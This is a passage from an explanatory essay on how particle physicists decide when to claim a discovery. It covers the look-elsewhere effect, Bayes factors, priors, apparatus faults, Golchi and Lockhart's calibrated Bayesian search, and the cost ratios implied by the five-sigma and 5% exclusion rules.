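The location of a signal can also be unknown. Even if no new particle exists, a histogram covering many masses will probably have a bump somewhere. The p-value at the most significant bump, called the local p-value, therefore overstates the evidence. This is the look-elsewhere effect. Physicists correct for it with a global p-value, the probability under H0 of a bump at least as significant anywhere in the search range. The global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give the example of ATLAS, the other CERN experiment that found the Higgs boson. Its signal had a local significance of 5.9 sigma but a global significance of 5.1 sigma over a search range of 110 to 600 GeV, a trial factor of about 100.

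A Bayesian treats the bump's location as another unknown parameter of H1. Averaging over it gives the same formula as before, except that W is now the range of masses and s is the precision with which the bump's mass can be measured. If the signal's strength is known, the Bayes factor is exp(z²/2) divided by W/(2.51s). This divisor is roughly the number of distinguishable positions in the range. Grosso and colleagues explain that it corresponds to the trial factor, a connection that Bayer and Seljak developed in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (2020).

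Suppose the physicist searches from 100 to 160 GeV and finds a five-sigma bump that she can locate to within 0.5 GeV. The range contains about 48 distinguishable positions. A frequentist would multiply the local p-value by 48, which reduces the significance to about 4.2 sigma. A Bayesian would divide 268,000 by 48 to get 5,600, which is below the required 9,900.

She should apply this penalty only once. If her 1% prior is for a particle anywhere in the range, averaging over the mass already accounts for the search. If a theory had fixed the mass in advance, there would be no location penalty.

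An unknown signal strength adds a second penalty, which has no counterpart in the frequentist correction and produces the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. To avoid the paradox, Bayer and Seljak set the width of the prior on signal strength according to the strength they observe. Grosso and colleagues note that a strict Bayesian could object to a prior that depends on the data.

The size of the location penalty depends on what counts as "elsewhere". A graduate student might include only the masses in one histogram, while the head of the experiment might include every search the collaboration has run. A single programme at the CDF experiment near Chicago scanned 5,036 mass distributions. By convention, physicists correct only for the range in the analysis they are publishing and rely on the high discovery threshold to account for the rest.

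Even that range is debatable. An earlier CERN collider, LEP, had excluded a Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV at the 95% level. Grosso and colleagues would still include those masses, since most physicists would want to claim a strong signal found there. A Bayesian can give those masses a low prior probability instead of simply including or excluding them.

### Choosing the width

When physicists estimate a quantity known to exist, the prior often hardly matters. Lyons gives the example of the Z boson, whose mass LEP measured as 91,188 MeV with an error of 2 MeV. Any reasonable prior is almost constant over so narrow a range, and the prior's width cancels out of the posterior. In a test between H0 and H1, only H1 has the unknown parameter, so the prior's width does not cancel.

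Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, demonstrate the difference by fitting a line plus a wave to simulated data and testing whether the line has a slope. With priors of standard deviation 2, the Bayes factor in favour of a slope was 2,465. Widening the priors to a standard deviation of 1,000 barely changed the estimates but reduced the Bayes factor to 9.89. With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, a researcher would claim a slope in the first case but not in the second.

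Jeffreys suggested taking the width from the error of a single measurement, arguing that nothing else in the problem sets a scale. Cousins doubts that this works in particle physics, where a result combines the events of interest with many sets of calibration data and it is unclear what a single measurement would be.

Another option is to spread the prior evenly over orders of magnitude, so that an effect is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. The prior density at x is then 1/(xL), where L is the natural logarithm of the largest possible effect divided by the smallest. Replacing 1/W with this density gives

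Bayes factor ≈ 2.51 exp(z²/2) / (zL)

The measurement error no longer appears in the calculation, so more data no longer weaken a result of fixed significance. In the kaon search, a prior spread evenly over the powers of ten from 1 in 10¹⁷ to 1 in 10⁸ would raise the posterior probability after a five-sigma signal from 87% to 98.5%. Cousins notes that physicists often talk in factors of ten, but he is not convinced that this reflects what they believe.

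*Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches* (Fowlie, 2019) tested the effect of the prior on a simplified version of the ATLAS search for the Higgs boson in photon pairs. Fowlie simulated the search many times with and without a Higgs boson, giving H0 and H1 equal prior probabilities. The main prior was flat in mass and spread the signal strength evenly over four orders of magnitude. A global significance of five sigma typically corresponded to a posterior probability for H0 of about 3 in 100,000, which is equal to a four-sigma p-value. With a 1% prior for H1 instead, that posterior would be about 0.3%, low enough to justify a claim at a cost ratio of 100.

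Thirteen other priors gave broadly similar results, except when they strongly favoured wrong values. A prior centred on a mass of 140 GeV, when the particle's mass was 125 GeV, reduced five sigma to about three. The width penalty was only one reason for the gap between the posteriors and the p-values. Most of the gap disappeared when Fowlie calculated the posterior using only the information in a p-value, which is that the result was at least as extreme as the one observed.

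The gap between the p-value and the posterior probability of H0 matters for weaker signals too. Fowlie reports a p-value of about 0.02 but a posterior probability for H0 of about 0.2 for a bump at 750 GeV that once excited physicists at CERN. The bump disappeared as more data came in.

### Bayes factors restated as sigmas

Fowlie converted posteriors into sigmas to make them familiar to physicists, but does not recommend the practice in general. Astronomers who study the atmospheres of planets around other stars have routinely used a different conversion. It comes from a formula that Thomas Sellke and colleagues published in 2001, which gives the largest Bayes factor that can accompany a p-value:

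Bayes factor ≤ −1/(e × p × ln p)

A p-value of 0.05, for example, corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5. Sellke and colleagues wanted to show how weak such evidence can be. The astronomers instead start with a Bayes factor and solve the formula for p.

*Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (Kipping and Benneke, 2025) urges astronomers to stop using the formula to convert Bayes factors into sigmas. Its most prominent example is a claim of three-sigma evidence for sulphur compounds in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b, based on Bayes factors from 17.5 to 68. A press release explained three sigma as a 0.3% probability that the observations had occurred by chance. But Thorngren and colleagues calculate that the formula turns a Bayes factor of only 23 into three sigma. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 23 leaves a 4.2% probability for H0, about 15 times the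 figure in the press release.

The two papers disagree about what is wrong with the conversion. Kipping and Benneke argue that it gives the highest significance compatible with a given Bayes factor. Thorngren and colleagues reply that it would give the lowest, if the formula applied. Their algebra is right, because the formula sets a maximum p-value for a given Bayes factor, and therefore a minimum significance. They object mainly that the formula assumes a fully specified H0 and a defined p-value test, and models of planetary atmospheres usually have neither.

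Both papers recommend reporting the Bayes factor itself, which the decision rule also uses. With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, a claim requires a Bayes factor above 100, so none of the values for K2-18b would be enough.

### A fault that mimics the signal

So far, we have assumed that either H0 or H1 is true and that the physicist understands her apparatus. She can treat known uncertainties, such as an imperfect energy calibration, as further unknown parameters and average over them. But she may have overlooked a fault that produces a bump just like the one a new particle would make.

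Suppose she assigns prior probabilities of 0.001 to such a fault, 0.01 to H1, and 0.989 to H0 with a sound apparatus. If the fault and the particle predict the data equally well, the data cannot change the odds between them. H1 stays 10 times as probable as the fault, so its posterior probability cannot exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

A five-sigma result with W = 10s almost reaches this ceiling. Allowing for a possible fault lowers the posterior from 99.85% to 90.8%. Claiming a discovery has an expected cost of about 9, compared with 0.9 for not claiming. More data from the same apparatus would reduce the chance of a fluctuation, but that chance is already negligible.

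However strong the signal, the physicist can justify a claim only if H1 is more probable than the fault by a factor greater than the cost ratio. Here, the probability of a fault would have to be below 0.0001. Checks on the apparatus could bring it that low only if they would expose more than 90% of such faults. Otherwise she needs an independent experiment.

We can only guess the probability of a fault, but 0.001 is not obviously too high. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when a calculation gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, such as one caused by a particle collider, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They infer from a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals that at least 1 in 1,000 papers, and perhaps 1 in 100, may be seriously flawed. Not every flaw would imitate a new particle, and physics may have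 a different error rate. But if the probability of a fault that imitated one were 0.01, the ceiling would be only 50%.

Stronger evidence can even lower the posterior. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, unanimous witnesses can never establish guilt with 95% certainty. The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and then falls, because a long run of identifications is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one with a guilty suspect. Likewise, a signal much stronger than H1 predicts should make a physicist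 suspect her apparatus.

A second experiment can raise the probability of a real effect above the ceiling even if its own evidence is not very strong. Suppose its apparatus also has a 0.001 probability of a fault that mimics the signal, and that faults in the two experiments are independent. If the first experiment has reached the 91% ceiling, the second needs a Bayes factor of only about 10 to justify a claim at a cost ratio of 100. If the first result came from a fault, the second experiment could match it only through a fluctuation or another fault.

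This depends on the experiments being independent. If the probability of a fault common to both, such as an error in a shared background calculation, is 0.0001, the ceiling is about 99.0%, just short of the threshold. When ATLAS and CMS announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, they had separate data from different detectors, but Cousins notes that their analysis assumptions were partly correlated.

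## What does such a rule look like in a real particle search?

So far the physicist has had two possible actions, claiming a discovery or making no claim. The teams looking for the Higgs boson also had to report which masses it could still have. In *A Frequency-Calibrated Bayesian Search for New Particles*, the statisticians Golchi and Lockhart (2018) derived a rule for making both decisions from one set of losses. They tried it on simulated data from CMS.

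Physicists usually answer the two questions in separate stages. First they test H0 against a particle at each mass in turn, take the smallest local p-value and correct it for the look-elsewhere effect. Then they go through the masses again, test whether a Higgs boson with the predicted signal exists at each one, and exclude the masses that fail at the 5% level. Golchi and Lockhart think a discovery claim should require five sigma after the look-elsewhere correction. In 2012 ATLAS had 5.1 sigma by that measure, and its paper used the word "discovery" once, in the conclusion. CMS had a local significance of 5.0 sigma, as Grosso and colleagues report, but its global significance was only 4.6 sigma, even over the narrow range from 115 to 130 GeV. The CMS paper used the word only in its introduction, to describe the goal.

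### Reporting a set of masses

In the new procedure, the physicist reports the set of values she still considers possible. The candidates are all the masses in the search window and "no particle", which stands for H0. If she drops "no particle", she is claiming a discovery. If she keeps only "no particle", she has excluded the Higgs boson from the window. If she keeps "no particle" and some of the masses, she has left the question open. The earlier cost matrix treated the last two outcomes alike, as making no claim.

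She can make two kinds of mistake, keeping a false value or dropping the true one, and each has a loss. For "no particle", these losses are A and B, as before. For a mass m, the loss is I(m) for wrongly keeping it and E(m) for wrongly dropping it.

| | Loss if the value is true | Loss if the value is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep "no particle"** | 0 | B (missed discovery) |
| **Drop "no particle"** | A (false discovery) | 0 |
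| **Keep mass m** | 0 | I(m) |
| **Drop mass m** | E(m) | 0 |

Because mass varies continuously, I(m) works as a rate. If it is the same at every mass, wrongly keeping a tenth of the window adds a tenth of I to the loss. The total loss is the sum of the losses from each mistake. A physicist who correctly claims a particle but reports the wrong masses avoids B, but incurs E for leaving out the true mass and a share of I for including the wrong ones.

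### The best set

Golchi and Lockhart prove that the set with the lowest expected loss follows two rules:

keep "no particle" when P(H0 given the data) > B/(A + B)

keep mass m when its posterior density > I(m)/E(m)

The density in the second rule is relative to an even spread, so it would equal 1 everywhere if a particle were certain to exist and every mass in the window were equally probable. Suppose the window is 80 GeV wide, and wrongly keeping all of it would be twice as bad as dropping the true mass. Then I/E is 2, and the physicist keeps the masses whose posterior probability per GeV is above 2/80, or 2.5%.

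The proof works by checking whether adding one more value to the set would lower the expected loss. Adding "no particle" adds B to the loss if a particle exists and subtracts A if none does, which is the same comparison as in the earlier choice between claiming a discovery and not claiming one. The first rule is therefore the earlier threshold A/(A + B), restated in terms of the probability of H0 instead of H1.

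A single mass has zero probability, so the proof adds a narrow interval around m. Including the interval increases the expected loss by about I(m) times its width and reduces it by about E(m) times the posterior density times the same width. The width cancels, leaving the second rule. Because the losses add, the physicist can decide on each value separately. Whether she claims a discovery therefore doesn't depend on how precisely she knows the mass.

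### The simulated search

CMS does not give outsiders its real data, so a member of the collaboration, Matthew Kenzie, supplied a simulated set. It contained the masses of photon pairs between 100 and 180 GeV, from collisions at 8 TeV. CMS physicists sort such events into nine categories, but some categories had very few events and analysing each one separately would have taken too much computing, so Golchi and Lockhart pooled all nine into one histogram with 322 bins.

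They gave "no particle" a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over the window. They modelled the background as a smooth curve of uncertain shape, and the signal as a bump shaped like a normal distribution. The signal strength is the actual size of the bump divided by the size the Standard Model predicts at that mass, so a Standard Model Higgs boson has a signal strength of 1. In their first analysis they let the signal strength vary, with a prior that made values from about 0.2 to 3 credible.

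To find the posterior, they drew a large sample of possible masses, signal strengths and backgrounds from the prior. They then brought in the data gradually, at each step discarding combinations that fitted badly and copying and adjusting those that fitted well. The posterior for the mass peaked at about 126 GeV. Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the mass lies between 124.58 and 127.30 GeV, which is called the 95% credible interval.

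### Solving for the losses

To apply the two rules, the physicist needs the ratio of A to B, and the ratio of I to E at every mass. Golchi and Lockhart worked out which loss ratios would produce the error rates that particle physicists already use, instead of asking physicists for the ratios. They set the rate of wrongly dropping "no particle" at 3 in 10 million experiments without a particle, which is the five-sigma standard. They set the rate of wrongly dropping a given mass at 5% of experiments in which a Standard Model Higgs boson exists at that mass.

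The first condition requires knowing how often the posterior probability of H0 is very small when H0 is true. Estimating this by simulating experiments without a particle and counting would take 10 million or more simulations, almost all of them far from the threshold. Golchi and Lockhart instead simulated experiments with a particle, in which the posterior probability of H0 is often very small. They then weighted each result by its probability under H0 divided by its probability under H1, which recovers the rate for experiments without a particle. They also replaced the slow sampling with a quick approximation to the posterior and fixed the signal strength at 1.

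The resulting threshold was 0.0066, so the physicist should drop "no particle" when its posterior probability is lower than that. For the simulated data, the estimated probability was zero because no draw in the final sample had the value "no particle". The true probability cannot be exactly zero, but even 1,000 independent draws without that value would put it below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. Golchi and Lockhart therefore dropped "no particle", which amounts to claiming a discovery.

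They kept the masses from 122.40 to 129.57 GeV, a range more than two and a half times as wide as the credible interval, although both involve a 5% chance of error. The credible interval describes this one data set, whereas the threshold for keeping a mass has to work across all the data sets a real particle could produce. In some of those, the signal is weak and the posterior is spread out, so the threshold must be low enough to keep the true mass even then. This is probably one reason a clear signal leaves a wide range of masses above the threshold.

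The threshold of 0.0066 is a posterior probability, while the five-sigma standard of 3 in 10 million is an error rate, so the larger number doesn't by itself mean a more lenient test. Fowlie gives a general bound that connects the two. If the prior odds are even and H0 is true, the chance that its posterior probability will be t or lower is at most t/(1 − t), or about 1 in 150 for t = 0.0066. In the calibration, the actual rate was some 22,000 times lower than this bound.

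*Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) sets the values of the outcomes first and derives the error rates from them, the reverse of the Higgs procedure. It assigns 10 units to a true discovery and −50 to a false one, then uses simulated data sets to find the cut-off on the Bayes factor that gives the highest average value. Choosing the more probable hypothesis every time gave an average of 2.50, and requiring a Bayes factor of at least 10 gave 3.56. The best cut-off in the simulations was 7. If making no claim is worth nothing and the prior odds are even, the exact cut-off is 50/10 = 5, but simulations can only locate it approximately.

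### A cost ratio of 150

The threshold on the posterior probability of H0 is B/(A + B), so a threshold of 0.0066 gives

A/B = (1 − 0.0066)/0.0066 ≈ 150

Someone who gave the particle an even chance and followed this rule would be acting as if a false discovery were 150 times as bad as a missed one. Nobody involved in the calculation held that view. Golchi and Lockhart started from the premise that a false discovery deserves a larger penalty than a missed one, but they derived the size of the penalty from the 3 in 10 million.

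The number also depends on the prior. With even prior odds, a threshold of 0.0066 means claiming a discovery when the Bayes factor is above about 150. If they had chosen another prior probability for H1 and repeated the calibration, the cut-off on the Bayes factor would have been the same, and so would the decision for every possible data set. Only the implied cost ratio would have changed:

| Prior probability of H1 | P(H0 given the data) at the threshold | Implied cost ratio A/B |
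|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66% | 150 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 87% | 0.15 |

A physicist who gave the particle a 1% chance beforehand would be only 60% sure of it at the threshold, but under the rule she would still claim a discovery. In the earlier example, with the same prior and a cost ratio of 100, she needed a Bayes factor of 9,900. If she gave the particle a 0.1% chance, the discovery she claimed would probably be false, and claiming it would make sense only if a miss were almost seven times as bad as a false claim.

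Golchi and Lockhart say that the loss ratio "responds to the choice of the prior", and they count this as an advantage because disagreements about the prior then have less effect on the decision. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach for Hypothesis Testing in Particle Physics*, Golchi had similarly interpreted the physicists' existing method as roughly equivalent to a Bayes rule with certain losses, certain priors or both, though we can't tell which from the method alone.

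Even with the same prior and the same error rate, the cost ratio can vary greatly between analyses. In Fowlie's simulated Higgs search, which also used even prior odds, the posterior expressed in sigmas was typically one to two sigma below the global significance. A five-sigma result would then leave H0 with a posterior probability between 3 in 100,000 and 1 in 740. The same conversion gives cost ratios of about 30,000 and 740, roughly 200 times and 5 times the earlier 150. The two analyses modelled the signal and the background differently, and those modelling choices have nothing to do with how bad an error would be.

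The losses are still the reason the procedure ranks possible data sets by the posterior odds, which average over all the masses, instead of by the best-fitting mass. Golchi and Lockhart expect this average to be statistically better behaved than the maximum that physicists normally use.

### Objections and omissions

Golchi and Lockhart report that fixing the signal strength at 1 for the calibration "was not popular with reviewers". ATLAS and CMS let the signal strength vary in their search for the Higgs boson, so that they could also detect a similar particle produced more or less often than the Standard Model predicts. Fixing the strength at 1 makes the rule most sensitive to the Standard Model Higgs boson and less sensitive to similar particles. Golchi and Lockhart reply that any prior on the signal strength trades sensitivity to one theory for sensitivity to another.

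*Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* gives a frequentist reading of priors that supports this reply. A frequentist can give more prior weight to the parameter values where she most wants the test to have power, without believing that the parameter probably has one of those values. On this reading, fixing the signal strength at 1 is legitimate for testing the Standard Model's prediction, but a poor choice for a search meant to find any Higgs-like particle.

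Golchi and Lockhart admit that they made the choice largely to save computing time. Drawing 1,000 samples from the full posterior took about two hours, so 100 simulated experiments would take about eight days. They would have to repeat this for every combination of mass and signal strength to set the thresholds for dropping masses. Spreading the work over many processors would make it feasible, but they did not try this.

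The journal's associate editor objected that the calibration isn't strictly frequentist. A strict frequentist would want the false discovery rate to be 3 in 10 million whatever the true background is, but Golchi and Lockhart averaged over the backgrounds that were still credible given the data. They reply that exact calibration is probably impossible with small samples, and that the usual method, which uses a single estimated background, is also approximate. With enough data, both methods give the right error rates.

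They also left out systematic errors, which they suggest including as further priors, especially where physicists can only judge the size of an error subjectively. For example, theorists calculate the expected signal as a series and stop after a few terms, and physicists can't measure the effect of the omitted terms by repeating an experiment.

An unrecognised fault that mimics the signal could matter more. Even if the particle had a prior probability of about one half, a fault with a prior probability above about 1 in 300 would keep the posterior probability of "no particle" above 0.0066, however strong the signal. The calibration would not reveal such a fault, because it simulates only experiments in which the apparatus works as modelled.

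Golchi and Lockhart call for a study comparing the procedure's power under different priors on the signal strength, which they did not have the resources to run. They fixed alpha at 3 in 10 million but did not report beta, the probability that the rule would miss a real particle. Without beta, even a physicist who had values for A and B could not calculate the procedure's Bayes risk, or tell whether that risk is lower than that of the two-stage method the procedure was meant to replace.

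## What costs does the five-sigma rule imply?

Golchi and Lockhart took the five-sigma standard as given and worked back to a cost ratio of 150. On 10 July 2012, six days after CERN announced the new particle, the statistician Tony O'Hagan asked the mailing list of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis what could justify the standard. Dennis Lindley, of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, had prompted the question, but O'Hagan says in *Higgs Boson*, his digest of the replies, that he worded it himself and was deliberately provocative. He argued that such an extreme requirement makes sense only if the particle was very improbable beforehand, or if the consequences of a false announcement were "dire in the extreme". He thought neither was true of the Higgs boson.

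The right-hand side of the decision rule is the prior odds against discovery multiplied by the cost ratio. If both are modest, a modest likelihood ratio should be enough to claim a discovery.

O'Hagan received more than 30 substantive replies. Some said that a false claim would have had dire consequences. One respondent pointed to 45 years of searching, tens of thousands of scientists and engineers, and billions of dollars, and wanted to be as sure as humanly possible. The field could also have lost its credibility, and then its funding. Other replies gave reasons unrelated to the consequences of a mistake. Earlier announcements at three sigma or more had proved wrong, a great deal could go wrong in the analysis, and physicists had looked for the particle at a long series of possible masses.

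O'Hagan accepted that there were good reasons for caution but called the five-sigma standard a "fudge". He thought physicists would surely announce a discovery if they were 99.99% certain of it and could justify that figure rigorously. Because they can't justify such a figure, they demand a very high significance from an analysis that they know leaves things out.

His figure gives an estimate of the size of the fudge. Requiring at least 99.99% certainty before claiming a discovery implies a cost ratio of 9,999. If the prior odds are even and the expected signal is 5, as in the earlier normal example, a physicist reaches that certainty at 4.34 sigma. At five sigma the likelihood ratio is 268,000, about 27 times what she needs. This factor of 27 has to cover everything the analysis omits, but in the earlier search with 48 distinguishable masses, the look-elsewhere effect alone would exceed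 it.

O'Hagan proposed a Bayesian analysis instead, using a range of priors and allowing explicitly for errors in the model. He expected this to be very demanding, and thought that allowing for model errors would be the hardest part. He wrote that without such an analysis, physicists don't really know whether their rule protects them or over-protects them.

### Counting chance bumps

The rule goes back to an estimate of how many false signals chance would produce. In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles by measuring the tracks that collisions left in bubble chambers. They calculated a mass for each combination of outgoing particles and plotted the masses in histograms. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated that physicists worldwide were measuring about 2 million collisions a year, which gave 35 million combinations. That was enough to fill about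 15,000 histograms of a typical size, 2,500 entries. He assumed each histogram had at least 10 places where a fluctuation could pass for a particle, making 150,000 potential bumps a year.

The chance of a four-sigma fluctuation is about 1 in 32,000, so Rosenfeld expected several a year, along with hundreds at three sigma. By the same arithmetic, a five-sigma fluctuation should occur about once in 23 years.

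His colleague Gerry Lynch had written a program to show how convincing these fluctuations could be. When a friend arrived with a four-sigma peak, the program hid the real histogram among 100 random ones drawn from a smooth curve. Rosenfeld and the friend then asked physicists along the corridor to pick the most surprising histogram, and the physicists often chose a random one.

Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. Experimenters who had spent a year and perhaps a million dollars were told to publish their bump anyway, but to treat anything below about five sigma as a reason to repeat the experiment. Both groups would be looking at the same data, so the difference must come from what each stood to lose. Theorists could waste their work by building on a fluke, and an experiment would be wasted if the experimenter didn't publish a real bump.

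Because physicists look for new particles in so many places, a strict threshold can be justified even if false claims aren't considered especially bad. On Rosenfeld's figures, moving from four sigma to five would prevent about 4.7 false bumps a year. If it also made physicists miss one real particle a year, five sigma would still be the better of the two thresholds as long as a false claim was more than about a fifth as bad as a missed discovery.

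Five sigma became a convention much later, in the mid-1990s, with the discovery of the top quark, according to research by the historian Allan Franklin reported in Staley's *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* (2013). In 1994 the CDF collaboration had a 2.8-sigma effect and deliberately claimed only "evidence". The following year CDF and a second collaboration, D0, claimed an "observation".

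### How strictly do physicists apply it?

Cousins calls the idea of a single fixed criterion mythology. He believes experienced physicists adjust their decisions informally to account for the p-value, the measured size of the effect, their prior belief, and their own sense of the costs and risks. Joe Incandela, who led CMS in 2012, similarly told Staley that five sigma is not absolutely necessary and that not every five-sigma result is correct (*Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice*, 2017).

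Some of the best-known discoveries support them. D0 claimed observation of the top quark at 4.6 sigma. In July 2012, CMS had five sigma from its most powerful detection modes, but only 4.9 when it added others as planned. It still announced the new particle.

*Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013) reports that journals are very reluctant to allow the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion if the result falls short of five sigma. But *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that physicists can still publish a weaker result as an indication that H0 may be false. For a physicist who does so, B is only the cost of withholding the word "discovery", so the cost ratio is higher than it would be if her only alternative were to say nothing about the particle.

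### Probability, faults and costs

Lyons lists four traditional arguments for five sigma. The first three are that many past effects at three or four sigma disappeared with more data, that searches cover many places, and that systematic errors are hard to estimate. The fourth is what he calls a "subconscious Bayes factor", physicists' unstated prior belief that the established theory is more likely to be right than its rival. None of these is a cost. In *Bayes and Frequentism*, Lyons adds one, the embarrassment of withdrawing a spectacular claim, but describes the reasons for five sigma as "not very convincing". Lyons (2023) again omits embarrassment from the reasons he gives in *Five sigma revisited*.

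The table sorts the main reasons by where they would enter an explicit calculation:

| Reason for a high threshold | Kind | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The search covers many places | Probability | Bayes factor, averaged over location |
| The new theory is implausible | Probability | Prior odds |
| Known systematic errors may be larger than estimated | Fault | Wider range of possible errors |
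| An overlooked fault may mimic the signal | Fault | A third hypothesis |
| A false claim damages reputations and funding | Cost | A |
| A claim may weaken as more data arrive | Cost | A and B |

The history of false claims doesn't fit into one row because it is evidence of how often both flukes and faults occur, and it also affects how people feel about the next claim. Counting it separately would partly repeat the other reasons. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) observes that after each false discovery, physicists tend to think the threshold should be higher.

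The last row comes from Incandela, who told Staley that a result can easily lose a sigma as physicists add data or change the analysis. A result that drops from five sigma to four is still solid, but one that drops from four to three is marginal. A drop to three can embarrass a laboratory even if the particle is real, so the embarrassment is partly a cost of correct claims. By the earlier rule for rewards, that part lowers B.

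A high threshold gives some protection against faults. Lyons considers a result whose uncertainty is mostly systematic and has been underestimated by a factor of two. A reported five sigma is then really 2.5, and the p-value is about 20,000 times larger than the physicists thought. A three-sigma result would fall to 1.5. But an overlooked fault can produce a false signal of any size. *Reproducibility and Replication* claims only that five sigma rules out chance as a plausible explanation, so physicists can concentrate on faults. Lyons passes on a more direct check from Cousins, which is to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, then judge whether errors of that size are plausible.

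Staley argues that costs are needed to explain where the threshold lies. The look-elsewhere effect and systematic errors are reasons to distrust a calculated p-value, but they do not explain why a trustworthy one should have to reach five sigma instead of three or eight. He says a false Higgs claim would have been extremely embarrassing and might have harmed funding, while too strict a standard would have delayed the research that a correct claim made possible. He accepts that these costs do not determine an exact threshold.

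Costs are only part of that explanation, because the decision rule multiplies them by the prior odds. Lyons gives the example of a claim that proton collisions violate conservation of energy. Physicists would want extremely strong evidence for that even if a mistake would not embarrass anyone.

Combining all these reasons in one number makes the number hard to defend in any particular case. Lyons finds it illogical to penalise an experiment that measures a single quantity because other experiments search in thousands of places, and he has suggested thresholds that vary from search to search. Physicists may also count the same reason twice. They usually apply five sigma to the local p-value, so the margin has to cover the look-elsewhere effect, but Cousins notes that some apply it after correcting for that effect.

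### From the threshold back to the costs

Running the decision rule backwards gives the costs for which five sigma would be the best threshold. In the earlier normal example, if the mean under H1 is m instead of 5, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(mx − m²/2). A threshold of x = 5 is therefore best when

(A/B) × prior odds against discovery = exp(5m − m²/2)

The table gives the cost ratio that satisfies this equation for several expected signals and priors:

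| Expected signal m | A/B if P(H1) = 50% | A/B if P(H1) = 10% | A/B if P(H1) = 1% | Chance of missing a real particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36,000 | 4,000 | 370 | 98% |
| 5 | 268,000 | 30,000 | 2,700 | 50% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 330 | 30 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3 in 10 million |

A fixed sigma level therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed cost ratio. The implied ratio is highest when the expected signal is 5 and falls steeply on either side. If a laboratory collects four times as much data, an expected signal of 5 becomes 10. A laboratory that kept the five-sigma rule would then be acting as if a false discovery had become 268,000 times less serious relative to a missed one, even though the consequences had not changed.

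This also qualifies O'Hagan's argument. If the expected signal is 5 sigma and the prior odds are even, a five-sigma threshold does imply that a false claim would be dire in the extreme. But if the expected signal is 10 sigma, five sigma is halfway between the two hypotheses, so it is the right threshold for someone who thinks the particle has an even chance of existing and considers the two errors equally bad.

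Lyons describes two runs of an experiment that counts events. In the first, H0 predicts one event on average and H1 predicts 10, and the experiment records 10. The second run is 10 times as long, so H0 predicts 10 events and H1 predicts 100, and the experiment records 31. Both results are slightly above five sigma. But the first is about 1.2 million times more probable under H1, and the second is about 120 million times more probable under H0. With even prior odds, a physicist should claim a discovery after the first run if a false discovery is less than 1.2 million times as bad as a missed one. After the second, she should claim one only if a missed discovery is at least 120 million times as bad as a false one.

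If the signal strength is unknown, the implied cost ratio depends on the width of the prior for that strength. With a flat prior for the strength and a 1% prior probability for H1, five sigma is the best threshold at a cost ratio of 680 if the width is 10 times the measurement error, and at 6.8 if it is 1,000 times the error. The second case matches Cousins's beliefs about the search for rare kaon decays. The experiment's proposed sensitivity was 10 times better, which would have lowered the ratio to 0.68. Anyone with those beliefs who thought a false discovery worse than a missed one should therefore have required more than five sigma.

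### Discovery and exclusion

Physicists usually exclude a new phenomenon at the 5% level, a much weaker standard than five sigma. Lyons explains that they regard a wrong exclusion as less dramatic than a false discovery. He quotes the physicist Glen Cowan's remark that if you are 95% sure your car keys are not in the kitchen, it's a good idea to start looking somewhere else.

This explanation implies a cost matrix with three actions:

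| | H0 true | H1 true |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim a discovery** | A | 0 |
| **Leave the question open** | 0 | B |
| **Exclude H1** | −I (a saving) | B + E |

E is the extra harm of wrongly excluding the particle, compared with leaving the question open. I is the saving from correctly excluding it, for example because physicists can stop looking there. The physicist should exclude H1 when

E × P(H1 given the data) < I × P(H0 given the data)

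Someone who is 95% sure the keys are not in the kitchen is right to leave if leaving wrongly is less than 19 times as bad as staying wrongly. It probably is less bad than that, because you can go back. But Cowan's 95% is a posterior probability, whereas the physicists' 5% is an error rate. To find the costs the 5% implies, we again need the prior and the expected signal.

With an expected signal of 5 and a 1% prior for H1, the 5% rule excludes H1 when x is below 3.36. At that threshold the data are 72 times more probable under H1, so the odds against H1 fall from 99:1 to 99:72. The rule is therefore best if a wrong exclusion is about 1.4 times as bad as a failure to exclude. With the same prior and signal, the discovery threshold implies that a false discovery is 2,700 times as bad as a missed one. These numbers fit Lyons's explanation well.

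They fit less well in other cases. If the expected signal is 3, the ratios become about 150 for exclusion and 370 for discovery, so the two standards imply similar caution. If the expected signal is 5, the prior odds are even and the excess is 3.36 sigma, a physicist following the 5% rule would exclude a particle that she should be almost 99% sure exists. In practice, that excess would make her consider a weaker signal than the one H1 predicts.

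The simple 5% rule would also exclude H1 one time in 20 when an experiment cannot detect the particle, even though H0 and H1 then predict the same results. To prevent this, physicists at LEP introduced a method called CLs. It divides the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one under H1 by the same probability under H0, and excludes H1 only if the ratio is below 5%. Lyons reports that physicists consider a similar safeguard unnecessary for discovery claims because the discovery threshold is already so strict.

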